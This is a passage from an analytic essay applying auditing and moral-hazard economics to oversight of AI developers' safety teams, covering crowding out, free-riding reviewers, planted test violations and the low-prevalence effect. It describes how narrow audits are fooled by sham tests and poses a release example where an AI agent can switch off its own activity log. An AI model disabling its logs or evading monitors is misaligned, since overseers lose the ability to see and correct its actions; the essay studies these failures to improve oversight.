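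This suggests that the same outside audit could have opposite effects on safety teams at two companies. A modest audit should make a team work harder if nobody has ever asked what it misses. But if the team already checks a good deal because it gets credit for its catches, an audit is more likely to replace some of that checking. I expect most real teams to fall somewhere between these cases, but we can't tell where from the models.

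### Why it matters that the upper check is narrower

Crowding out may do no harm. In the first table, the violation rate and the number of untested runs are both lowest when the team is idle. If the auditor sees everything the team would have seen, the board loses only the team's salaries.

Ewert and Wagenhofer argue that the upper tier usually sees less than the tier below it. In their model, the enforcement agency can discover only what the accounting system recorded, not the company's true result, so it can catch a manager who misreports the books but not errors already in them. The accounting firm can catch both. When strong enforcement leads the accounting firm to put in less effort, managers cheat less, but honest errors in the books go uncorrected, and the reports can become less accurate overall. This holds even if enforcement costs nothing.

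Their second reason is peculiar to accounting. A manager who inflates a low figure is sometimes right by accident, because the true result was high and the books had it wrong. Enforcement prevents these accidental corrections along with the fraud. The same could happen at an AI developer if engineers bypassed a faulty test that blocked harmless runs, but the safety team should presumably repair the test rather than count on engineers to ignore it. The argument about scope applies much better to AI developers.

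Ewert and Wagenhofer find that, because of the two effects, the company is always worth more under perfect enforcement than under none, but that some imperfect level of enforcement is generally best.

A safety team that works alongside engineers can see things that an auditor reading the records months later cannot. It might know that an engineer ran the required test on an old copy of the model, or chose settings under which nothing could fail. In both cases the records show a completed test. An engineer can break the rule by skipping the test or by running a sham one, and we assume that both save the same amount of time. The team recognises both violations, but the auditor recognises only a skipped test.

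An engineer who wants to cut corners will now always prefer the sham test, since it is less risky whenever the auditor is working. Skipped tests disappear, so the auditor finds nothing and, if it is paid for what it finds, stops auditing. In the running example, violations then occur in 50% of runs and checks in 20%, just as if the board had never appointed an auditor. The records would look much better than before while the auditor kept working.

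This result is extreme, because in practice sham tests take some effort to set up, and engineers who would readily skip a test may be unwilling to fake one. Still, a narrow audit can improve the measured part of the work and leave the total unchanged. An auditor can reduce the problem by repeating some tests itself, but this takes far more work than reading a file and so raises k.

### Evidence from the oversight of financial auditors

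Financial auditing is the obvious place to test these models, since many countries have added a public body above the accounting firms. Most of the evidence supports more oversight. Ewert and Wagenhofer cite four empirical studies consistent with the usual view that stronger enforcement improves reporting: Hope (2003), Ernstberger, Stich and Vogler (2012), Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), and Brown, Preiato and Tarca (2014).

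These studies are weaker evidence on the effort of the middle tier. Ernstberger, Stich and Vogler, for example, looked at Germany's new enforcement regime and found that unusual accounting adjustments, a common sign of manipulation, declined, while shares became easier to trade and companies' valuations rose. All of this could happen because accounting firms worked harder, or because managers became more honest out of fear of the enforcer while accounting firms worked less, as in the running example, where violations halve while the team cuts its checks. Germany also reformed auditor oversight and introduced new rules on auditor independence at around the same time, so it is hard to attribute the results to any one change.

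*The oversight of financial reporting in Germany*, a dissertation from the University of Tübingen, examines the work of the accounting firms more directly. It measures the quality of an audit by whether the enforcer later announced an error in the audited accounts. This measure has the same weakness as a safety team's count of catches, since a rise in announced errors could mean worse audits or a more active enforcer. The dissertation concludes only that the two-tier German system is "potentially able" to find and punish companies that manipulate their earnings.

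Hours worked would be a better measure of effort than fees, if accounting firms disclosed them. In Ewert and Wagenhofer's model, the fee in a competitive market has to cover the accounting firm's expected penalties as well as its work. Fees could therefore rise after a reform partly because firms were charging for the risk of penalties.

*On the Impact of Corruption on Managers' and Controllers' Behavior* (Belhaiza, Charrad and M'Hallah, 2022) describes two further results in its literature review. Siggelkow and colleagues added whistle-blowing to a game between a manager and a controller, and found that it makes the manager put in more effort and the controller less. This theoretical result is another case of crowding out, with a whistle-blower in place of the auditor. Lowen and Samuel ran an experiment in which inspectors searched for evidence against firm owners who could bribe them. The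 inspectors put in less effort than would have maximized their earnings. If people in a safety team behave the same way, the team will check too little even when the incentives are right, and a board can't assume it will get the rates in the tables.

There is decent evidence that a second tier of oversight improves the final product in accounting, but very little on whether the tier below it puts in more or less effort as a result. The crowding-out prediction rests mainly on theory for now.

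### When less checking is a sensible division of labour

Suppose a safety team used to review the logs of every kind of run. Internal audit then starts sampling the logs of short training runs on older models. The team stops reviewing those logs and spends the time on AI agents that can change the company's code. Is the team shirking by leaving those logs to internal audit?

The safety team is probably not free-riding when it checks the agents itself and leaves short runs on old models to the auditor. The auditor works afterwards, so it makes sense to give it the cases that can wait. An untested run on an old model is unlikely to do much damage before the audit, while an agent with access to the code could do it within the hour. If the team kept the short runs and left the agents to the auditor, the number of checks might be the same, but nobody would be able to stop an agent in time.

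Checks and audits deter engineers equally well at a committed rate of 21%, but for 100 runs the checks cost 21 and the audits cost 42, so the team should do the work. The auditor would be the better choice if it had software that compared logs automatically for less than the cost of a check.

The auditor's lateness can also weaken its threat. An engineer may expect to leave the company before the audit, or care less about a penalty that is months away. If engineers discount such a penalty by half, an auditor working alone would have to re-examine 40% of runs to deter them, rather than 20%. At 2 per audit, that comes to 80 per 100 runs.

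This assumes that the auditor covers what the team has dropped and keeps covering it. In the equilibrium with b = 12, only the auditor is checking. If the board then cuts the auditor's budget, nobody checks anything until the team notices and starts again. That could take a while, because the team no longer opens logs and has no way to see violations rising. For the handover to be sensible, the auditor therefore needs a fixed programme of work, and the team needs some warning before that programme changes.

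The team also needs to be open about the handover. A board can't tell from the violation rate whether its team has made a reasonable handover or is free-riding, because both can produce the same rate. A team that has thought the handover through can name the runs it no longer checks, explain why they can wait, and show where the audit plan covers them. A team that has drifted into relying on the auditor usually can't, and may not know which runs the auditor checks.

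### When the auditor relies on the safety team

The auditor can also rely on the team. So far it has picked runs without using the team's records, so it sometimes re-examines a run that the team has already checked, which is wasteful if checks are perfect.

Suppose instead that the team truthfully marks each run as checked or unchecked, and the auditor looks only at the unchecked ones. An audit is now more likely to find something, and the auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the violation rate is q = k/b = 22.2%. It audits 12.5% of the unchecked runs, and the team checks 8.6% of all runs. The violation rate falls from 25% to 22.2% without any change in rewards or penalties.

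But the team can mark a run as checked without opening the log. If the auditor never re-examines runs marked as checked, a false mark fully protects the team from L. The team would then mark every run as checked, the auditor would have nothing to audit, and violations would return to 50%, the rate without an auditor.

To keep the marks honest, the auditor has to re-examine some of the runs marked as checked. With the same penalty of 20, it would have to re-examine 12.5% of them, the same share as for unchecked runs, so the records would not reduce its work. If the penalty for a false mark were 100, 2.5% would be enough. But when the marks are honest, these audits find nothing, so the auditor needs a commitment to carry them out. In practice, a careful analyst also sometimes misses a violation, which looks like a false mark from outside, so the larger penalty would fall on some people who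 did the work.

The problem gets worse if the party that reports a violation also profits from it. In *Monitoring Managers Through Corporate Compliance Programs*, Angelucci and Han (2010) model an authority that wants companies to police their own staff, a shareholder, and a manager the shareholder employs. The manager can break the law, which benefits the manager personally and raises the company's expected profit. The shareholder can set up a compliance programme, which produces evidence of a breach with some probability, and can then report the evidence or hide it. If nobody reports anything, the authority investigates with some probability, at a cost.

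Angelucci and Han find that internal monitoring helps the authority only if the manager's personal penalty is low. If the penalty is smaller than the gain from a breach, the manager will break the law unless the company pays for good behaviour, and monitoring lets the company get it more cheaply. If the penalty is larger than the gain, the manager will obey the law unless the company pays for a breach. Monitoring then makes breaking the law cheaper, because a dishonest company can confirm that it is getting the breach it pays for.

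A regulator who relied on reports from an AI developer's safety team would have to consider that skipping a test can get a product out sooner, which can benefit the company as much as the engineer. Even an entirely honest team might hand its findings to executives who would rather withhold them.

Angelucci and Han also find that the authority should reduce the company's penalty when the company comes forward with evidence, but only by enough to make reporting worthwhile, because a larger reduction would weaken the deterrent against breaches. The manager should get no reduction when the company is the one that reports. The company should also get no reduction merely for having a compliance programme, since a company that wants its staff to break the law may have set one up too.

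## Free-riding among several reviewers of the same work

A safety team that leaves runs for the auditor to check is free-riding between tiers. People can also free-ride within a tier, when several of them are responsible for checking the same thing. A developer might ask three reviewers to approve a model before release, hoping that one will notice what another misses. Each may then look less carefully because the other two are checking too.

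An auditor crowds out the safety team by deterring engineers, but a fellow reviewer can do so without deterring anyone, because only one person needs to catch each flaw. Reviewers in the same tier also can't penalise each other for missing a flaw.

### Sharing the return on effort

Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analyses groups in which nobody can see how hard each member works. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, explain that pay can then depend only on the joint result. If the members divide that result among themselves, their shares must add up to the whole.

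Suppose three reviewers split a bonus equally, and every hour of review adds 6 to it. An hour costs the reviewer 3, so the group gains from it. But the reviewer who does the work gets only 2, a third of the return, so nobody does it. In a team of n people, each bears the full cost of their own hour and receives 1/n of the return. Unequal shares don't solve this, because a larger share for one reviewer means a smaller one for the others.

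Holmstrom's solution is to stop paying out everything the team earns. The board could pay each reviewer 60 if the joint result matches ten hours of work from everyone, and nothing if it falls short. A reviewer who skips one hour then saves 3 but loses 60. The reviewers can't run this scheme themselves, because after a shortfall they would rather share the remaining money than give it up. Someone outside the team has to keep it, so the principal is needed for more than monitoring.

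The scheme relies on people who don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that it doesn't generally produce the right effort from risk-averse people. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member of the team after a bad result. It keeps people working under a wider range of conditions than other contracts that keep the money within the team, because each member has only a small chance of being spared.

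Both contracts require a result that reflects effort, but the outcome of a release reflects effort only loosely. Group penalties would therefore often fall on people who had done their work.

### When one reviewer is enough

Reviewers may free-ride even if nobody has to share the reward. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) studied a group that needs only one member to act. He linked this situation to the "diffusion of responsibility" that Darley and Latané described in 1968, in which each bystander leaves it to the others to help.

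Suppose a release has a flaw that any of n reviewers would find by looking. Looking costs a reviewer C, and each reviewer gains B if somebody catches the flaw, with B larger than C. These capitals are separate from the c and b of the running example. A reviewer who looks gets B − C for certain. A reviewer who stays out gets B unless all the others stay out too. If each of them stays out with probability s, that comes to

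B × (1 − s^(n−1)).

In the mixed equilibrium the two options are worth the same, so s^(n−1) = C/B and

s = (C/B)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody looks is s^n. With C/B = 0.1, the figures are:

| Reviewers | Chance that each stays out | Chance that nobody looks | Average number who look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 31.6% | 3.2% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 56.2% | 5.6% | 2.2 |
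| 10 | 77.4% | 7.7% | 2.3 |

A single reviewer always looks at the work, but each additional reviewer raises the probability that nobody does, toward a limit of 10%. Adding reviewers doesn't benefit the reviewers either, since each one's expected payoff is B − C regardless of how many there are.

These percentages assume the release is certain to have a flaw. If only one release in five has a flaw, looking yields B only a fifth of the time, so C/B in the formula becomes 0.5. The chance that nobody looks is then 25% with two reviewers and 35% with three, although a reviewer working alone would still look every time.

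*Cooperation as a volunteers dilemma and the strategy of conflict* suggests making a volunteer more likely by increasing the damage from failure. With three reviewers, doubling B lowers the chance that nobody looks from 3.2% to 1.1%, but no increase in B brings it to zero.

The prediction about group size is less reliable than the formula suggests. In laboratory games, people volunteer more often than the equilibrium implies, though less often in bigger groups. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, finds that if people somewhat dislike not knowing the odds, a larger group can be guaranteed to produce a volunteer, because some members always act and others never do.

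The game also has equilibria without randomness, in which one reviewer looks and the rest do not. These are better for the group because someone always catches the flaw and only one person incurs C. But every reviewer would prefer that someone else do the looking. A manager can settle this by naming a reviewer, and once everyone knows who it is, nobody gains by deviating.

### Two people watching the same machine

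Psychologists call the loss of effort in groups social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, looked for it in a task much like reviewing. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant control room for about 48 minutes. Alongside two other jobs, they supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers, and they could verify each of its 144 diagnoses by opening the raw data. The researchers told some participants that a partner at the next workstation was supervising the same system and that only the team's performance would count.

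People working alone fully checked 112.3 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 84.6. Pairs together covered 125, counting each diagnosis that at least one partner checked, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone. They would have covered about 137 if both partners had worked as hard as people working alone and had skipped diagnoses independently of each other. Loafing therefore eliminated roughly half of the extra coverage a second person could have provided. The sample was too small to rule out that the other half was a real gain.

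The gap also grew over time. Pairs did better than individuals for about the first eight minutes, but then individuals began to check slightly more and members of pairs slightly less. The two groups reported similar levels of motivation and responsibility for the result, so asking reviewers whether they take their duty seriously may not reveal much.

Some people instead work harder because they expect little from a partner, which psychologists call social compensation. This also makes sense in the volunteer's dilemma. With two reviewers, if one skips the review more than 10% of the time, the other should always do it. But in the earlier automation experiments that Cymek and colleagues review, people with a partner checked less. To compensate, people need some idea of what their partner is doing, which these participants couldn't see.

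*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments, in which the automation sometimes failed. Participants with a partner found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. A second set of pairs, who expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards, checked about as much as people working alone, and together they found more failures than one person did. This is the best evidence here for holding reviewers individually responsible, because both sets of participants worked in pairs on the same task.

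Reviewers can also free-ride on a machine. In an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin, 42 students inspected circuit boards for defects, some after a robot had checked the same boards. Those following the robot found 3.3 of 5 defects on average and those working alone found 4.2, according to Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023). The students with a robot believed they had taken responsibility for the task, but The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that they "looked for defects less attentively than those who worked alone". A record of which boards each student examined would not have revealed this difference in attention.

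### Village roads in Indonesia

Laboratory tasks last an hour, and nobody loses anything if they go wrong. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment with real money in 608 villages in Java, each about to build a road with a government grant of roughly $8,800. A small elected team in each village bought the materials and hired the workers, and could steal by billing for more than it used.

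Olken tested two kinds of oversight. In randomly chosen subdistricts, he arranged for the government's audit agency to audit every project instead of the usual 4%, and villagers knew this before construction began. Separately, randomly chosen villages each received 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where the team accounted for its spending, some with an anonymous comment form. To measure theft, engineers dug core samples from the finished roads, surveyed local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken compared the resulting estimate of the true cost with what each village claimed to have spent.

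The audits cut missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%. The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

Although the average effect was small, the invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 points and did nothing for missing materials. Olken attributes the difference to free-riding. A worker who exposes wage fraud may get the stolen wages back, while a villager who exposes a missing truckload of gravel shares the benefit of a slightly better road with everyone else. Villagers' ignorance of the materials fraud is a less likely explanation, because their suspicions tracked overcharging for materials more closely than they tracked missing wages. The invitations also reduced missing wages less in villages where more of the workers came from outside and so couldn't attend the meetings,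 although Olken calls this result speculative.

The same villages can be used to test free-riding between tiers. Olken assigned audits and invitations independently, so some villages had both. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a working paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, compared the four combinations. The table shows missing spending for each. It counts only invitations sent through schools, because village leaders could steer the others towards their supporters.

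| | No special audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Invitations worked nearly as well as an audit in villages that weren't audited, but had no effect in those that were. In the published version, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) estimate that audits reduced the effect of invitations by more than 90%. A fifth of the money was missing even with an audit, so there was still plenty to find. Villagers facing an audit were also less likely to attend the meetings or speak at them, perhaps because they thought their own efforts would make no difference.

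This is direct field evidence that an auditor can crowd out checking by the people below. The groups are fairly small, though, and Olken didn't design the experiment to compare them. The villagers were also volunteers, whereas a safety team is paid to check and may be slower to stop.

### More guards and less security

Adding reviewers could even leave an organisation worse off than having just one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons for caution in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). First, guards may shirk because they count on one another. Second, one fault may defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-mode error, and each new guard is another potential insider threat. Third, people who feel well protected may take bigger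 risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

Cymek and colleagues describe his calculation of the effect of shirking, in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. If a lone reviewer catches 90% of flaws and each new colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two reviewers together catch 93.8%, three catch 93.6%, four catch 90.8% and five catch 83.2%. The assumption is plausible for the first colleague, because having a partner reduced the share of diagnoses that people checked in the 2016 experiment from 78% to 59%. That a fourth or fifth colleague would have as large an effect is a guess.

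Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, adds other dangers, such as guards losing the belief that they are valued members of a team. But Bunn points out, and Sagan acknowledges, that these arguments only show the need to think carefully about the size of the guard force, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

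Redundancy can work very well if the reviewers fail independently. Three reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws, for unrelated reasons, together miss one in a thousand. If all three rely on the same test summary and it omits 5% of flaws, they miss at least those flaws, and a fourth reader of the summary would miss them too. So independence depends on what reviewers look at as well as how hard they work.

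Giving each reviewer a different question to answer deals with the shirking, because each is then in the first row of the volunteer's table, with nobody to leave the work to. However, Baldenius, Melumad and Ziv (2002) argue in *Monitoring in Multiagent Organizations* that if reviewers tend to be harsh or lenient with everyone, each should see part of every engineer's work, because comparing the engineers then cancels the bias. Their model assumes that reviewers need no motivation, so it leaves out the free-riding that this overlap could cause. In the model, assigning each reviewer one engineer is better if reviewers report only a combined figure for everyone they watch.

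### One release and three signatures

Suppose a developer releases a model only after a safety team, a security team and a release committee have approved it. The model will work as an AI agent on customers' code, and it has a flaw that lets it switch off its own activity log. The safety team could find the flaw by testing the model's behaviour, the security team by reviewing its permissions, and the committee by asking for the evidence behind the first two approvals. All three may approve the model without checking, each assuming that another would catch such a flaw.

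The order of signing also matters. If the committee signs last and can see whether anyone has checked the work, it will do the check itself when nobody has, since B is larger than C. The two teams can anticipate this and leave the check to the committee, which is probably the least able to do it. In practice, the committee sees only the signatures, and after two of them it is tempting to assume that somebody checked.

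The developer can avoid much of this free-riding by asking each signer a different question. The safety team might answer for how the exact version customers will get behaves, and the security team for what the agent can reach and change. The committee would answer for whether anything is left that neither team covers. Neither team covers the log, so the committee should assign it to one of them before the review starts.

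Even within a team, reviewers can free-ride on each other. The form should therefore name the person who examined each question and state what that person opened or ran. In *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, Li and Schnedler (2024) study when declaring a single person responsible solves a free-rider problem. Their title describes an arrangement that would suit a release, in which everyone shares the credit if it goes well and one person answers for it if it doesn't. But naming a reviewer only settles in advance who will be blamed, unless that reviewer has enough time and the authority to refuse to sign.

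Naming one person also means that no second person checks the work, which may be too risky when a flaw could do serious damage. In those cases, the developer can name two people and have each work from the raw evidence and record a finding before seeing the other's. Both should know that someone, perhaps the auditor, will assess each of their records separately. This doubles the reviewing effort from C to 2C, so it makes most sense for the few questions where the harm from missing a flaw would be hard to undo.

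## Keeping a monitor at work when there is little to find

A named reviewer with enough time and real authority may still stop looking carefully after months of finding nothing, because a reviewer who is rewarded for catching problems gets no reward when there are none.

In the running example, a check is worth 2q − 1 to the team, or −0.9 if engineers skip 5% of tests. For checking to break even at that violation rate, the board would have to raise r from 2 to 20. At a violation rate of 1%, r would have to be 100. The auditor's penalty also weakens as violations become rarer, because the auditor can't punish the team for missing violations that never happened. With r at 2, L at 20 and the auditor re-examining 10% of runs, a check gains the team q(r + aL) = 4q before its cost. At q = 5% that is 0.2, which is less than the check's cost of 1.

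### Stealing from your own till

Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, uses a restaurant example to explain one way to keep a monitor working. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. Only Bob knows whether he counted. Whether Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch or for reporting none, Bob can collect it without counting. A flat wage removes his reason to lie but gives him no reason to count.

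So Ann sometimes takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. If he doesn't count the money, he won't know which report will get him paid.

Rahman's formal version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, has a worker and a monitor, and effort costs each of them 1. The principal usually tells the worker to work, but secretly tells the worker to shirk, say, 10% of the time. The monitor earns 1.11 for correctly reporting work, 10 for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing for a wrong report. Checking earns the monitor 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of effort. Always reporting "worked" without checking earns 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1, and always reporting "shirked" earns 0.1 × 10 = 1. Guessing is therefore no better than checking, and slightly larger payments make checking the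 better choice.

If the principal asks for shirking only 1% of the time, the payment for correctly reporting it rises to 100. Rahman acknowledges that payments must grow without limit as these secret requests become rarer, and that real payments may be capped.

Ann's offer fails when a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, because Bob then loses his wage by telling the truth. This never happens in Rahman's equilibrium, where the worker follows instructions. But a safety team's main job is to find violations that nobody arranged, so the board has to investigate each reported violation it didn't plant and pay for the real ones. This is fairly easy when the evidence is hard, as with a skipped test, but much more difficult when it is soft.

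### How many violations to plant

Let s be the share of runs in which the auditor plants a violation, and M the team's penalty for missing one. The team earns r for catching a plant, just as it does for a real violation. If it checks a run, it expects qr + sr − c. If it doesn't, it expects −sM. It therefore prefers to check when

qr + s(r + M) ≥ c.

With r = 2, c = 1 and M = 18, this becomes 2q + 20s ≥ 1. If no engineer skips the test, q = 0 and the auditor needs to plant violations in at least 5% of runs. Plants have an advantage over both r and L because the term with s doesn't shrink as engineers become more honest.

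A smaller share helps in proportion to its size. Engineers are still willing to skip the test if the team checks at most 20% of runs, so the equilibrium remains mixed when the share is below 5%.

| Planted share s | Check rate p | Violation rate q | Real violations missed, per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% | 40 |
| 1% | 20% | 40% | 32 |
| 2.5% | 20% | 25% | 20 |
| 4% | 20% | 10% | 8 |
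| Just over 5% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Without plants, the outcome in the last row could not last.

Reliably checking 21% of runs deters every engineer, so the board doesn't need every run checked. It can get that rate by having a computer draw 21 runs in every 100 for the team to check and having the auditor plant a violation in just over 5% of those, or about one. The engineers don't know which runs the computer will draw, and the team doesn't know which of its runs contains the planted violation. Checks then cost 21 per 100 runs instead of 100. The planted violations also expose analysts who sign off runs without reading the log.

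If a careful check catches a violation only 90% of the time, the share of planted violations has to rise from 5% to 5.6%, and a fully diligent team will still miss one plant in ten and incur a penalty of 18 for each miss. The board can avoid punishing bad luck by judging the team on a batch of plants. Out of 20 plants, a team that checks every run it should will miss 2 on average, while a team that checks only half of those runs will miss 11.

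### Making a plant that works

Rahman lists many organisations that already do something similar. The United States airport security agency smuggles weapons past its own inspectors, and government investigators have carried nuclear materials across the border to test the patrols. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in with all the money. When Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, pays people to judge image quality, it mixes in images whose quality is known.

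These tests give the monitor a reason to work only if the planted threats look real. Many airports have software that projects pictures of bombs, guns and knives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners have said they sometimes spot the projected threats because they look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) measured how much this matters. They had 83 professional screeners search images from the screeners' own airport, including 600 that the software had altered.

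In about one altered image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, such as a bomb lying crooked in a tray where the laptop and belt were straight. Screeners found these threats more easily, and the researchers estimate that without this flaw the airport would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%. Another flaw, where the threat seemed to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe, had no measurable effect. Loose items in a tray produced far more flawed images than packed bags did, so the researchers recommend projecting threats into moderately full bags.

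A small share of recognisable plants does little damage in the model. If the team can recognise one plant in six at a glance, only the other five give it a reason to check properly, so the auditor has to plant violations in 6% of runs instead of 5%. If the team can recognise all of them, it will catch every plant and check nothing else, and violations will go back to 50%. A board should therefore be suspicious of a team that catches every plant while the auditor keeps finding real violations in runs that the team passed.

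A planted violation must also do no harm if the team misses it. If an auditor asks an engineer to skip the test on a live run, that run really is untested. It would be safer to take a run that passed its test and remove the result from the copy of the log that the team sees. Rahman makes a related suggestion about the worker who shirks on request. The principal loses that work, but could avoid the loss by asking the worker to do something harmless instead, "like changing the color of his socks".

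Catching a planted test can cause trouble too, if an analyst halts a run or wakes an executive over it. Airports deal with this by telling the screener at once that the threat was a test. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe separate messages for a projected threat that the screener caught, one that the screener missed, and an alarm raised when the software had projected nothing. The last message tells the screener to take the alarm seriously. A safety team would need to tell its analysts just as quickly whether they had found a test, or they might start to assume that anything alarming is one.

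Nobody should be able to warn the team, either. In Rahman's formal version, the worker knows about the request to shirk and could tell the monitor, a weakness to collusion that Rahman calls "notable". Ann avoids this problem because only she knows. An auditor should likewise plant violations without the engineer's help and keep the list from the team's managers. The team does need to know that plants exist and roughly how common they are, or the plants can't affect its choices. The same conditions apply to outside evaluators who test a developer's monitoring by trying to get something past it.

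### People miss what they rarely see

The team described so far stops checking because it gains too little from it. But people who are trying hard also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues, searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

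*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was present, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless object did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no clear advantage over novices. The average effect is probably somewhat inflated, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results.

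The effect was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that an empty image was empty, so people learn to expect nothing. Safety teams seldom get such feedback, so the effect may be smaller for them than in the laboratory. A board should still hesitate before repeatedly telling its analysts that the runs they passed were fine.

Paying more for rare finds only partly helps. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduced the effect, but a target's frequency influenced searchers more than its reward did. With a higher r, an analyst may therefore open the log but still lack the attention needed to notice something in it.

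Planted test cases act on a monitor's expectation that there is little to find. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in another 50 images that all contained a T and told students afterwards whether they had found it, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary images. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements and had two possible targets, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

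The benefit did not spread to targets that the researchers never planted. In one experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. Those who saw only one of the letters in planted images got better at finding that letter but not the other. This may be because, as eye tracking showed, students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often but did not look at more of the image before giving up.

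Planting violations has a serious limit, because a safety team may get better at finding only the kinds that are planted. If an auditor plants only skipped tests, the team may become excellent at spotting those but no better at noticing a test that an engineer ran on an old copy of the model. The auditor can vary the plants, but only among kinds of violation that someone has already thought of. Even a small share of a given kind helped in Becker and colleagues' experiments, where the letter that made up only 20% of the plants still became easier to find.

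### Bounties and false alarms

A monitor with a strong incentive to find problems will also report some that don't exist. Bob's case shows that a bounty must at least depend on somebody confirming the finding.

Confirmation doesn't solve the whole problem, because an honest analyst often has to decide whether a doubtful sign is worth reporting. Suppose a certain gap in the log appears in every run where the engineer skipped the test, and also in 10% of runs where the engineer did the test properly. If engineers skip 1% of tests, then about 11 runs in 100 will have the gap, and only one of them will be a violation. Let x be the chance that a gap means a violation, here 9%. A correct report earns r, and a false alarm costs f, the price of holding up a clean run that Agarwal and colleagues build into their game. Reporting pays when

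x > f / (r + f).

With r = 2 and f = 1, the team reports only signs that are right at least a third of the time, so it doesn't report the gaps and misses every violation. With r = 20, it reports any sign that is right more than 5% of the time, so it catches the violation but also raises about ten false alarms.

The penalty for missing a plant has a similar effect. If a twentieth of all runs contain a plant with the same gap, and the penalty for missing one is 18, the team will report every gap it sees. In practice, plants seem to increase false alarms in some tasks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared plants with the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram. In one arrangement, volunteers searched simulated images in pairs. In the other, one person searched each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add planted targets, which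 raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

In the more realistic of Chen and Howe's two experiments, people found more real targets with the plants but also raised more false alarms. The researchers found no evidence that people got better at telling targets from non-targets, and concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. Their experiments were small, with seven pairs of first readers in each, and compared plants with a second reader instead of with no safeguard. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar pattern in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only short bursts of frequent targets increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

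Becker and colleagues saw no such increase. This may be because their targets were black letters on white, which are easier to be sure of than Chen and Howe's faint shapes on a noisy background. A safety team's evidence is probably more like the faint shapes.

Extra false alarms can still be worth accepting. If an untested run does 20 units of harm and a needless delay does 1, accepting ten false alarms to catch one untested run prevents more harm than it causes. But the board may never decide how many false alarms to accept for each catch, leaving its bounties to determine the mixture by accident. Rahman's contract controls the mixture by also denying Bob his wage if he reports a mismatch that doesn't exist. An auditor can do something similar by including some runs that it has tested itself and knows to be clean, and marking the team down for alarms on those.

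### Why auditing records produces records

Asking to see the team's files would be much easier than all this. An auditor can read a checklist in minutes, and the team can produce one for every run. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask model explains the problem with relying on them. In the model, a person divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The person will work on two tasks only if an extra hour on either pays about the same, so rewarding the task the employer can measure draws effort away from the one it can't.

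Suppose an analyst can spend an hour either reading a log or completing the file showing that someone read it. If engineers skip 5% of tests and catching a skipped test earns the analyst 2, an hour of reading earns 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 on average. If each complete file earns 0.5 through a good audit score, the analyst will spend the whole week on files, and the team will catch nothing even as its records improve every quarter. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that when nobody can measure an important part of a job, weak incentives or even a fixed wage may be best.

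The accounting scholar Michael Power described the same thing happening to whole organisations in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors had come to examine systems of control more than the work those systems governed, and that organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. A safety team audited this way would choose tests that produce tidy records over tests that might find problems, and would hire people to maintain those records.

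An auditor can repeat the check on a sample of runs that the team passed, or plant violations for the team to find, instead of reading records. The table compares what each method shows about a team that never opens a log, assuming engineers skip 2% of tests.

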